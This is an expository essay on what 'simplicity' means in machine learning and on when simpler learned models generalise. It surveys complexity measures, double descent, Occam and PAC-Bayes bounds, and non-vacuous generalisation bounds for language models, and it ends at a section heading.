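# Simplicity preferences in AI training and when simpler learned models generalise

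## What it means to generalise, and what "simple" can mean

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a mathematical function, called a model, to examples so that it gives useful answers on other cases. Training adjusts the model's parameters (in a neural network, mostly weights on the connections between its units) until its answers match the examples. Usually many settings of the parameters match the examples about equally well but give different answers on other cases, so something has to determine which setting training produces. Occam's razor is the old advice to choose the simplest, and much of current practice follows it, sometimes deliberately and sometimes not. Whether that is wise depends partly on what "simple" means, and researchers use the word for at least six quantities.

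### Training error, new data and the gap between them

A loss function ℓ scores each answer, for instance by the squared difference between the model's prediction and the correct value. The training loss is the average score over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where h is the model, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its correct answer. Training reduces this loss, but people want the model to have a low average loss on inputs outside the training set.

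Theorists assume that all examples, both those used in training and new ones, are drawn independently from a single random source, called the training distribution. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) attribute the whole difficulty of learning to the mismatch between the loss that training minimises and the loss on new examples. The difference between these losses is the generalisation gap, which practitioners estimate by holding back some examples during training and testing on them afterwards.

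Suppose ten points lie roughly on a straight line. A constant function underfits them because it misses the trend, so it predicts both these points and new ones badly. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients and can pass through all ten points exactly, but it may overfit by swinging wildly between them, so that its training error is zero and its error on an eleventh point is very large. A small gap between training error and error on new points doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since the constant function has almost no gap and still predicts badly.

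The discussion so far concerns new data from the same source as the training data. A deployment environment, meaning the inputs and conditions a model meets in use, may be a different source, in which case a held-out test reveals little about how the model will perform there. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives arithmetic as an example. The models of the time did well on sums with few digits and often failed on long ones. Someone who trained on short sums and tested on other short sums would have measured a tiny generalisation gap and learned nothing about performance on long sums, which are out-of-distribution (OOD). An argument that simple models do well on new data from one source therefore does not automatically apply to data from another.

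### Open and tacit preferences

Designers can state a preference for simplicity openly, by adding a complexity penalty to the training objective:

total loss = misfit to the data + λ × complexity.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two most common versions, the complexity term is the sum of the squared weights (the L2 penalty) or the sum of their absolute values (L1). Anyone can see what such a penalty discourages, and can strengthen or remove it.

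Other preferences are tacit. Even without a penalty, the architecture, the random starting weights and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step) favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. This tendency is called inductive bias, or simplicity bias when it favours functions that are simple by some stated measure. Because tacit preferences aren't written down, researchers have to find out by experiment what they favour.

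Preferences also differ in how strict they are. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, contrasts restriction biases, which rule solutions out, with soft inductive biases, which only rank them. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, has a restriction bias. It applies the same small pattern detector at every position, so it cannot apply different rules to the left and right halves of a picture. A softer design would leave the weights unconstrained but penalise departures from this structure.

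### Counting parameters

The easiest measure of simplicity is the number of parameters. It makes obvious sense for polynomials, since each extra coefficient allows another bend. Belkin and colleagues use parameter count to define a model class's capacity.

A parameter count can understate or overstate complexity. *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, a 2019 paper, gives a smooth formula with one real-valued parameter that can reproduce any dataset, including sound and images, to any desired precision. The parameter's digits encode the data. Conversely, a network with a billion weights, all set to zero, computes a constant. In *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) distinguish model complexity, which concerns everything a model class could express, from function complexity, which concerns the one function that training produced. Model complexity only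 sets an upper limit on function complexity, and a parameter count is at best a measure of that limit.

### The size of the weights

A norm measures how large the weights are overall, typically as the square root of the sum of their squares. A model with a smaller norm counts as simpler because small weights tend to give smooth functions, whereas large weights let the output change abruptly when the input changes a little.

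Belkin and colleagues give a favourable case for using the norm to measure simplicity. They fitted ten data points with a weighted sum of random ReLU features, which are hinge-shaped functions placed at random and then held fixed, so training chose only the coefficients. With 40 features, the fitted curve was jagged and its coefficient norm was about 695 on their scale. With 4,000 features, the curve passed through the same ten points but looked much smoother, and its norm was about 159. The smoother curve is a hundred times more complex by parameter count, but its norm is less than a quarter of the jagged curve's, which matches how much simpler it looks.

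The sum of squared weights is a worse measure of simplicity when training can change every layer. A ReLU unit outputs max(z, 0), so multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A network that computes 3 · max(2x, 0) has weights 2 and 3, whose squares add up to 13. Multiplying the inner weight by ten and dividing the outer one by ten gives 0.3 · max(20x, 0). This is the same function, so its predictions on old and new data are unchanged, but the squares now add up to 400.09. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) bases a well-known critique, discussed below, on applying this rescaling to whole layers.

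One repair is to take the smallest norm among all rescaled versions. In the example, both weights are then √6, so the norm is √(6 + 6), or about 3.46. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as desirable in a measure but not required, because large networks have many other ways to represent the same function with different weights. That seems reasonable. Ordinary training does not arbitrarily multiply one layer by a thousand, so norms can still be informative for comparing networks trained in the same way, though they are weak evidence across different training procedures.

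### The description length of the weights

A third measure is the number of bits needed to write the weights down in a code fixed beforehand. It differs from the norm because a number can be small in value and still have many digits. Abudy and colleagues point out that a network could in principle store an entire corpus as a bit string inside a single weight. If that weight lies between 0 and 1 and has a billion digits after the decimal point, it counts as one parameter, and an L2 penalty adds less than λ to the loss. Its description length is billions of bits, which reflects how much information the weight contains.

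The length of a model's description depends on the code used to write it. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a short description, while the smaller number 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, has a long one. Under a different code the order could change. There is a theory of how to choose codes for models and data, but once a code is specified, measuring the length only requires counting.

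The length of the description still depends on the weights, not only on the function they compute. Rescaling two layers so that the changes cancel leaves the function the same, but may lengthen the description if the new weights take more digits to write. Adding a thousand unconnected units certainly lengthens it, also without changing the function.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity avoids this dependence on the weights. It is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that computes the function. Two rescaled copies of a network have the same Kolmogorov complexity because they compute the same function. The measure also captures regularities that encoding the weights one by one would miss. If a network's million weights are successive digits of π, they look patternless, but a short program can generate them all, so the function has low Kolmogorov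 complexity.

No general procedure can compute a function's Kolmogorov complexity, because there is no general way to rule out a program shorter than the shortest one found so far. But the length of any program that computes the function is an upper bound. Wilson's practical method is to compress the trained model and measure the file. Given the architecture, the function's complexity is at most the file's length in bits plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of that length. A small file therefore proves that the function is simple, but a large file doesn't prove that it is complex, because the compressor may have been poor.

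### Share of parameter space, and flatness

If we repeatedly draw a network's weights at random from the distribution that supplies its starting weights, some functions will turn up far more often than others. The share of draws that yield a given function measures how simple that function is relative to the architecture. The negative base-2 logarithm of the share expresses this in bits, so a function that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a value of ten bits.

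Sampling random weights until they happened to reproduce a real trained network's behaviour would take far too long. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead start from the trained weights, move outwards in many directions until the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount, and estimate the volume of the region inside. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the probability of landing in that region at about one in a number with 360 million zeros. This is equivalent to roughly 1.2 billion bits, more than it would take to store 31 million weights at 32 bits each. Either the volume estimate is still too low, a tendency of the method that Scherlis and Belrose discuss at length, or the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the starting distribution. It is probably best not to rely on the absolute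 figure. Comparisons between networks are more useful, and in their experiments networks that had overfitted occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well.

Flatness is an older idea related to this one. A solution is flat if its weights can change noticeably before the loss rises, and sharp if a slight change raises the loss a lot. A common measure uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues λᵢ give the curvature in different directions. The effective dimensionality, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) for a chosen constant α, roughly counts the directions with high curvature, which are the ones the data determine.

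Rescaling is a serious problem for measures of flatness. Dinh and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make a solution's steepest direction arbitrarily steep without changing the function. They also proved that if flatness means the volume of the connected region of nearly equal loss, then every non-trivial minimum of such a network is infinitely flat, because the region stretches along all the rescaled copies. Flatness in this sense therefore cannot distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The share of random draws avoids this problem because it is a probability, and therefore finite, and because it is a property of the whole function rather than of one point in weight space. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports a direct check in which rescaling the layers left the function's share unchanged. Wilson accepts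 that Hessian flatness depends on how the parameters are written, but maintains that its link with generalisation is no accident, since flat solutions tolerate less precise weights and so compress better.

### Examples needed to learn it

The last measure is the number of random examples a learner needs to reliably reach a set level of error on new examples from the same distribution. By this measure, a function is simple if a learner can find it from little data.

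The number of examples needed to learn a function depends on the learner as much as on the function. Suppose the true function is a straight line and the data has no noise. A learner that considers only straight lines needs two points to identify it. A learner that considers all polynomials up to degree fifteen, with no preference among them, needs sixteen points to rule out the alternatives, even though the line's Kolmogorov complexity is the same in both cases.

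Effective model complexity is a related quantity that is easy to confuse with this one. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, describes it as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with close to zero error. Fitting examples does not by itself show that a procedure has learned anything from them, since it may be able to fit even a million random labels. The quantity does help locate the phenomenon that did most to discredit parameter counting.

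### Double descent

In the standard textbook account, a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the model gains parameters. The error first falls because the model underfits less, then rises because it overfits more. Belkin and colleagues extended this curve to models with more parameters than most textbooks consider.

In their cleanest experiment, they fitted random Fourier features, which are fixed random waves, to 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Training chose only the coefficients, and when many choices fitted the data perfectly, they took the one with the smallest norm. As the number of features grew, test error followed the familiar U and then rose sharply to a peak at 10,000 features, one per training example. The classifier at the peak had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, eventually to below the bottom of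 the U, and a model with infinitely many features did better than any finite one. This pattern is called double descent. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model first fits the training data perfectly.

At the threshold in this setting, there are as many features as examples and generally exactly one perfect fit. That fit has to use every feature, including those almost unrelated to the data, with huge coefficients that cancel out only on the training points. With more features than examples, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and the minimum-norm rule selects the one with the smallest norm. The norm and the test error rose to a peak together and then fell together. The parameter count increased throughout, so neither "fewer is better" nor "more is better" describes the results.

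The evidence for neural networks is messier. Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 MNIST images with ten output classes. The threshold was near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Allerbo and Schön noticed that the small networks in that experiment started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, while the large ones started from random weights. The second descent begins just where the method changes, so they think it may be an artefact. But when they used random starts for all sizes on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, the second descent still appeared as the number of hidden units increased.

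Allerbo and Schön then plotted the same errors against their own complexity measure, which is low when a model's internal features respond to different inputs in similar ways and high when the responses are unrelated. Random features and random forests (averages of many decision trees) still showed double descent. Neural networks did not, because past a certain size, larger networks were less complex by this measure. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reached a compatible result with a different measure, the effective number of parameters used on unseen examples. By that measure, bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions. An earlier paper, *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), went further, arguing that double descent outside neural networks appears only because the raw parameter count combines two different kinds of complexity. Allerbo and Schön object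 that the effective-parameter measure in that paper is implicitly defined through the generalisation error, so plotting error against it could never have shown double descent. If they are right, the absence of double descent in those plots explains little. Their own measure does not use test error, so their results still count against using the number of parameters to measure a neural network's complexity.

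Another way to test the parameter count is to hold it fixed and change how the model is chosen. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image classifiers of many widths on data in which a fifth of the labels were random. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimiser, showed the double descent peak. Averaging the predictions of many networks of the same width, sampled to approximate a full Bayesian treatment, gave no pronounced peak. With entirely random labels and a width near the threshold, the ordinary networks were confidently wrong, with a test loss of 8.66. The average had a test loss of 2.30, the same as giving each of the ten classes a probability of a tenth. Cheng and Spiegel still describe the cause of double descent as not well understood in full generality.

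Double descent matters here as a counterexample, but it is less common in practice than its fame suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that studies that train language models at many sizes generally do not find it, possibly because practices such as stopping training early remove the peak in test error.

### Wilson's argument for soft preferences

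Wilson uses a polynomial to argue that none of this is mysterious or peculiar to neural networks. Let the model be f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ with a very high maximum degree, and add the penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, so that each higher power of x is penalised more heavily than the one before. If the data lie on a line, the good fit with the smallest penalty uses only the constant and linear terms. If the data bend, the higher terms contribute only as far as they improve the fit enough to offset the added penalty. In his experiments, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than a plain quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, at every training-set size and on simple and complicated targets alike. A degree-150 version could fit pure noise exactly and still give sensible curves on structured data. The number of parameters hardly mattered, because the penalty's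 ranking of solutions produced the generalisation that people had expected to require a limit on size.

On this account of double descent, training below the threshold uses extra parameters to fit the data, and the effective dimensionality of the solution rises. At the threshold and beyond, the candidate solutions all fit the training data perfectly, so which one training finds depends on its soft preferences. As parameters increase further, flat solutions take up a growing part of the parameter space and training finds them more easily, so effective dimensionality falls and test error falls with it. Wilson shows effective dimensionality and test error moving together in a linear model and in ResNet-18, a standard image network. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) had already found that effective dimensionality, computed from the training data alone, closely tracks test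 performance among models whose training loss is near zero. Wilson adds that physicists had described double descent by 1989.

Wilson is responding to a line of work, begun by Zhang and colleagues in 2016, which argued that the theory of generalisation needed rethinking because networks can memorise random labels. His polynomial is a good answer to that argument, since it also memorises noise and nobody finds it mysterious, but it is a less complete explanation of neural networks. The polynomial's preference is explicit and was written by hand to suit smooth targets, whereas a network's is implicit, and Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for compressible solutions. His account of the second descent also relies on a Hessian measure, which has the weakness that Dinh and colleagues exposed. He does establish that a very large model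 class can generalise well whenever the preference within the class suits the data, and that simplicity should not be judged by the size of the class.

| Measure | What it counts | Can one compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Adjustable numbers in the model | Yes, trivially |
| Norm | Overall size of the weights | Yes, but rescaling changes it |
| Description length of the weights | Bits to write the weights in a fixed code | Yes, once someone has chosen the code |
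| Kolmogorov complexity | Bits in the shortest program for the function | No; a compressed file gives a ceiling |
| Share of parameter space | Probability that random weights yield the function | Only by estimate, and estimates of the share tend to run low |
| Flatness | How far the weights can move before the loss rises | Approximately, but rescaling changes the Hessian versions |
| Examples needed | Random draws before a learner reaches a set error | By experiment, for one learner and one source at a time |

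## The argument from a short description to low error

There are few short rules, so a short rule that fits a lot of data is unlikely to have done so by luck. Blumer and colleagues made this argument precise in their 1987 paper *Occam's Razor*, which is still the clearest mathematical case for preferring simple models. Simplicity here means short description length, and the conclusion applies only to new data from the training distribution.

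### The Occam bound and its proof

Suppose every input has one correct answer, and training returns a rule h that is right on all n training examples. Let k(h) be the number of bits in the description of h, in a code fixed beforehand. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state the Occam bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error(h) ≤ (k(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

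The error is the probability that h is wrong about a new example from the training distribution. The number δ is the risk, chosen in advance, of drawing a misleading training set.

The proof starts with a single rule that has error greater than ε and was chosen before anyone saw the data. It gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it gets all n right with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). For instance, a rule that is wrong on 7% of inputs gets 10,000 examples all right with a probability of about 1 in 10^315.

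Training chooses its rule after seeing the data, though. It searches through many rules, and if enough of them are bad, some will fit by luck. The argument therefore has to count the rules with short descriptions. No description in the code can be the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. If we toss a fair coin and write down the results as bits until they spell out a description, any particular k-bit description comes up with probability 2^(−k). One run of tosses can produce only one description, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. This result, Kraft's inequality, implies that at most 2^k rules have descriptions of k bits or fewer.

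Each rule h has its own threshold, ε(h) = (k(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. Substituting this into e^(−εn) gives δ × 2^(−k(h)), so a rule whose error is above its threshold fits all the data with at most that probability. The probability that this happens for at least one rule is no greater than the sum of these terms, which is at most δ by Kraft's inequality. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the data, including the one that training returned, has an error no higher than its threshold.

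If a rule with a 1,000-bit description fits 10,000 examples, then for δ = 0.05 its error is at most (693 + 3)/10,000, or about 7%. The 3 comes from δ, so requiring much more confidence raises the bound only slightly. Doubling the length of the description roughly doubles the bound.

A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to describe. If it fits 50,000 examples, the bound on its error rate is about 222, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. For the bound to fall below 1, the description must be shorter than about 72,000 bits, or 1.44 bits per training example. When there are two possible answers, random guessing has an error rate of one half, so a useful bound requires a description shorter than 0.72 bits per example. A table of the training answers needs at least one bit per example, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for memorisation.

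The bound depends on the length of the learned rule's description, and hardly at all on how many other rules training could have returned. Yang, Li and colleagues give the example of replacing an expert's class of candidate rules with a generic class a million times larger. If all rules in a class get descriptions of equal length, the larger class adds about 20 bits to each description. With 10,000 training examples, this raises the bound on error by 0.14 percentage points.

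### Is the choice of code arbitrary?

The proof assumes that the designer fixed the code before seeing the data. Without this assumption the bound would be worthless, because someone could train the million-weight network, then invent a code that describes it with the single bit "1", and claim an error below 0.01%. The proof excludes this by dividing the total risk δ among the rules in advance, which leaves no share for a rule invented afterwards.

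A more serious objection is that even a code fixed in advance is arbitrary, because a different code can change which rules are short. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, traces this objection to Judea Pearl, who remarked in 1978 that such results depend on the number of candidate rules and not on their nature. Daniel Herrmann illustrated the point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects from a small set of rules with long descriptions and has a parallel guarantee. The proof above supports both of them, because the only property of a rule it uses is its share of the risk, and a designer could give the largest shares to the most complicated rules.

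There are some partial replies. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that if a broader language describes every rule in at most C times as many bits as a specialised one, then switching to it multiplies the length term in the bound by at most C. For two general programming languages, a rule's description lengths differ by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other, and this limit is the same for every rule. A translator of 100,000 bits adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the bound when there are a billion examples, but makes the bound useless when there are 10,000. A designer who can't decide between codes can allow 1,024 of them by using the first ten bits of each description to identify the code, which adds only ten bits to its length.

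None of these replies can make every rule short. The theorem shows that if someone ranks the rules before seeing the data, and a highly ranked rule then fits, luck is a poor explanation of the fit. It therefore doesn't show that rules people find simple predict better than others. Human intuitions about simplicity matter here only if they are a good guide to which rules will fit.

### Independent examples from one source

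The proof multiplies the probabilities of fitting each example, so it assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one source, and it limits the error only on further draws from that source. In a 2026 sequel under the same main title, Sterkenburg notes that statisticians disagree about how often this assumption is realistic. Peter Grünwald thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, while Glenn Shafer is more sceptical. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that people act on predictions, and that their actions can change the distribution the data came from.

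Designers can sometimes make the premise true by drawing the training set at random from a large archive. The bound then holds for the rest of the archive, whatever it contains. This doesn't answer Kelly, who worries about what happens afterwards. Text raises another difficulty, because each word depends on the words before it. One can treat whole documents as the independent examples, but this leaves far fewer examples. The work on language models described below uses a different kind of bound instead.

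### Does training return short rules?

Ordinary training doesn't search for short descriptions, and the million-weight example suggests that the networks it produces have descriptions that are far too long. But the proof covers every rule at once, so the bound holds no matter how the rule was found. One can train a network in the usual way, compress it, and apply the bound to the compressed network.

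The guarantee then applies to the compressed network. If compression changes some of the answers, the compressed network may no longer fit all the training examples, in which case the bound for a perfect fit doesn't apply. Nearly all the useful results for neural networks therefore rely on an extension of the bound to imperfect fit.

### No free lunch

The remaining premise is that the source has a short rule in the chosen code, since otherwise training could not find one. The standard objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which go back to work by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s. In a simple version, a coin toss decides the correct label of each of finitely many inputs. The labels a learner has seen then give no information about the others, so every learner has an expected error of one half on unseen inputs. Averaged over all possible labellings, a learner that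 prefers simple rules does no better than one that prefers complicated rules. Sterkenburg's 2023 paper gives the modern version, in which every learning algorithm is inadequate on some source where another algorithm is adequate. Pedro Domingos concluded in 1999 that no general argument could show simpler rules to be more accurate, because for every domain where they are, there is another where they aren't.

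These theorems don't contradict the Occam bound. There are 2^10,000 ways to label 10,000 inputs with two labels, and rules of 1,000 bits or fewer can produce at most 2^1,000 of them. If coin tosses decide the labels, the probability that any such rule fits is at most 2^(−9,000). A learner would then almost certainly find no short rule that fits, and would get no guarantee. The bound is valid whether or not the source has a short rule, but it is useful only when there is one.

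Goldblum and colleagues answered the objection in 2023 by arguing that real data are compressible. Almost all possible labellings have no description much shorter than a plain list, but the datasets people collect often do, so an average over all labellings reveals little about the problems people care about. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, and one can partly check it in any particular case, because finding a short rule that fits the data is evidence that their source has one. It is less satisfying as a general defence of simplicity, because it relies on past datasets to support a preference for future ones, and justifying that step is the old problem of induction. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews the philosophical attempts to justify Occam's razor and finds that serious difficulties remain in doing so without circularity. It accepts that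 past success in science can provide some support, provided one is careful about which version of the razor was responsible for that success.

### What learning theory justifies, according to Sterkenburg

Sterkenburg's two papers are the most careful attempt I know of to work out what is left of Occam's razor after these objections. He accepts that no argument can justify a preference for simplicity for every source of data. He instead defends a justification relative to a model, by which he means the set of candidate rules that a learner brings to the problem.

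The VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures the simplicity of a set of rules, not of a single rule. It is the size of the largest group of inputs that the set's rules can label in every possible way. Its advantage over description length is that it doesn't depend on how the rules are written down. It also isn't determined by the number of parameters, since sine curves with one adjustable frequency have infinite VC dimension. According to the central theorem of statistical learning theory, training error is a reliable guide to true error for all the rules in a set at once, whatever distribution the data come from, if and only if the set's VC dimension is finite. The guarantee is stronger when the VC dimension is lower.

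Sterkenburg draws a means-ends argument from this theorem. Anyone who wants its guarantee has to start from a simple set of rules, whether or not the world is simple. This advice has a limit, because the simplest possible set contains a single rule and leaves nothing to learn. The theorem also guarantees only that training will find nearly the best rule in the set, and even that rule may have high error. How simple the set should be therefore depends on what the designer already knows about the problem.

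This argument applies poorly to modern networks, since nobody chooses them for their small sets of candidate rules. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper defends a weaker norm of trading some fit for simplicity. The designer arranges the candidates into a sequence of nested sets with increasing VC dimension, and training minimises the training error plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the set a rule comes from. John Norton, another philosopher, objects that any such ordering is a disguised factual assumption about the domain. Sterkenburg answers that the ordering is a good bet even for someone who doesn't believe that assumption. In his example with 100 sets, the preference for simplicity roughly halves the margin of error in the guarantee if the best rule is in the 25th set, and increases it by 2 or 3% if the best rule first appears in the 100th.

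Losing only a little doesn't help much if the guarantee was already too weak to use. Sterkenburg replies that the designer can tell from the outcome whether the bet has failed. A rule from an early set with a high training error suggests that the early sets are bad, and a rule from far along the sequence suggests that the ordering was wrong. Either result gives the designer a reason to start again.

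I find this convincing as a case for having some ordering, but it doesn't help us choose one, as Sterkenburg says himself. He also admits that one step isn't fully proved. He can show that minimising training error alone doesn't achieve the weaker guarantee when the candidates as a whole have infinite VC dimension, but he has no theorem that rules out every other alternative to penalising complexity. He makes no claim about early stopping and similar techniques, and he leaves double descent for later work. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the 2023 argument and objects that "simplicity" is rather vague and that the razor's broader relevance to decision making is obscure. The charge of vagueness doesn't apply to the theorem, in which VC dimension has an exact definition, but it is fair against anyone who cites the theorem to support simplicity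 in some other sense.

### Imperfect fit

Real models make mistakes on their training data, and real data contain noise. For these cases, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give a standard bound on the generalisation gap. For losses between 0 and 1 it is

error on new data − error on training data ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

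Here P is a prior, the probability distribution over rules that the designer fixes before seeing the data. Setting P(h) = 2^(−k(h)) turns ln(1/P(h)) into k(h) × ln 2, the same term as before, so preferring rules with shorter descriptions is equivalent to giving them higher prior probability.

The square root makes the guarantee much weaker. With 1,000 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap can be as large as 18.7 percentage points, whereas a perfect fit guaranteed an error of at most 7%. Reducing the gap to 7 points takes about 71,000 examples. An imperfect fit is much weaker evidence than a perfect one because ordinary sampling fluctuations can make a moderately bad rule look better than it is. These fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of examples.

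With this bound, a designer can accept lower accuracy in exchange for a shorter description. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces a language model with a simplified version built from a limited pool of concepts, and counts the possible simplified versions instead of the possible settings of the weights. Its bound must therefore include extra terms for the error the replacement introduces.

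### PAC-Bayes and noisy weights

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument from a single rule to a distribution over rules. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The designer again fixes a prior P. After seeing the data, training produces a second distribution Q, called the posterior, and the model makes each prediction with a rule drawn at random from Q. For a neural network, this usually means adding random noise to the trained weights. One common version of the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

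average error of Q on new data ≤ average error of Q on training data + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules h drawn from Q. It is large when Q concentrates on rules that have low probability under P. If Q puts all its weight on one rule h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is almost the same as the one for a single rule.

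Noise helps because a weight that works at low precision needs fewer bits. This is Wilson's point about flat solutions, expressed in bits. Suppose a weight's prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and training moves the weight to 1. If the network still works with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on that weight, the divergence is about 3.3 bits. If it still works with noise of 0.5, the divergence is about 1.2 bits. A weight that has no effect on the answers can keep its prior distribution, so its divergence is zero.

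In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the bits-back argument to equate the divergence with the code length for transmitting a sample from Q. The sender can choose any weight value within the noise and use the choice to encode part of another message. The receiver gets those bits back, so they don't count towards the length of the network's description.

The bound holds for every Q at once, so Q can be chosen in any way during training. But the bound is useless if the prior puts little probability near the solution. Some PAC-Bayes inequalities are also tighter than others. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses one with an adjustable constant. Earlier compression-based work on language models fixed that constant beforehand, but in the newer version one can choose the best value after seeing the data,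 without a penalty. The paper reports that this gives its tightest guarantees.

### Bounds that are informative for real networks

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees only what was already known, such as an error rate below 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical bounds, including those based on VC dimension, are often vacuous for large networks, as are many standard applications of PAC-Bayes to their weights. For a long time this was a good reason to doubt that the theory applied to deep learning.

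In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with random weights and many more parameters than training examples. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues used compression to produce the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. Their bounds treated whole documents as the independent examples. Because modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, they had to compress the models more than a hundredfold, which, according to Finzi and colleagues, severely reduced the models' performance. A bound for such a degraded model is a weak explanation of why the original works. In another paper that year, Lotfi and colleagues moved from documents to tokens, the words and word fragments that language models predict one at a time.

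Finzi and colleagues built on the token-level approach. They keep the contexts from the training text and ask how the loss would change if the source generated a new next token for each one. This removes the need for independent tokens. A language model's loss can be arbitrarily large when the model gives almost no probability to the token that occurs, so they smooth its predictions by mixing in a small uniform probability over the whole vocabulary. They also quantise the model, rounding its weights to a few bits each.

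The main quantity in their bound is the complexity C, the length of the model's description in nats (units of 1.44 bits) divided by the number of training tokens. They consider models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the best use of a fixed computing budget. With 3 bits per weight, C is then roughly a tenth. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a typical calculation runs as follows:

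| Contribution to the bound on the gap | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C × loss of a random guess (about 11 nats) | 1.2 |
| Smoothing | 0.5 |
| Rounding the weights | 0.1 |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, against 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, 3.8 nats to about 45, and 11 nats to the whole vocabulary. The bound is far from vacuous, but also far from the performance people observe. Much of the improvement comes from replacing a leading term proportional to √C with one proportional to C, which reduces that term from roughly 2.5 nats to 1.2 in this example.

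Finzi and colleagues then evaluated the bound on Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 4 bits per weight and δ = 0.01. Both the bound and the training loss improved as the models grew. The terms for rounding and for variation in the loss shrank, but the two largest terms did not, because the number of parameters per token stayed constant. The researchers had to leave out the largest model, which failed to quantise properly, and interpolate the values for the two smallest. They also estimated description length from the loss curve during training, using a prequential code (explained in the next section). This gave weaker bounds at these sizes, but it suggests that the information in a model grows more slowly than its parameter count, in which case C itself would fall with scale. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is evidence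 of low complexity but doesn't explain it.

Counting bits per weight works badly when the model grows but the data do not. With two billion training tokens and a billion 4-bit weights, C is about 1.4 and the bound's largest term alone is about 15 nats, which is worse than random guessing. *Requential Coding* (2026) avoids this problem with a code whose length isn't a fixed number of bits per weight. The code relies on self-generated training data and a student model distilled from the original. For models of various sizes trained once through the same 2 billion tokens, the bound became tighter as the models grew, and the true test loss also improved. The bound was also tighter than that of an idealised 4-bit method in which rounding the weights did no damage, although the older method remained competitive for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data. This result is more useful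 for explaining why larger models generalise well, because it doesn't need the data to grow with the model.

Another approach is to describe only what training changed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies language models that receive further training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The new model can be reconstructed from the original and the change in its weights, so only the change needs a description, and the method compresses it to very few parameters. Prompts have even shorter descriptions. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits if all tokens are equally likely. That is still too long to give a useful error bound with 100 examples, so *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* uses a more informative prior, which gives plausible prompts shorter descriptions.

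### What such a bound certifies, and for which data

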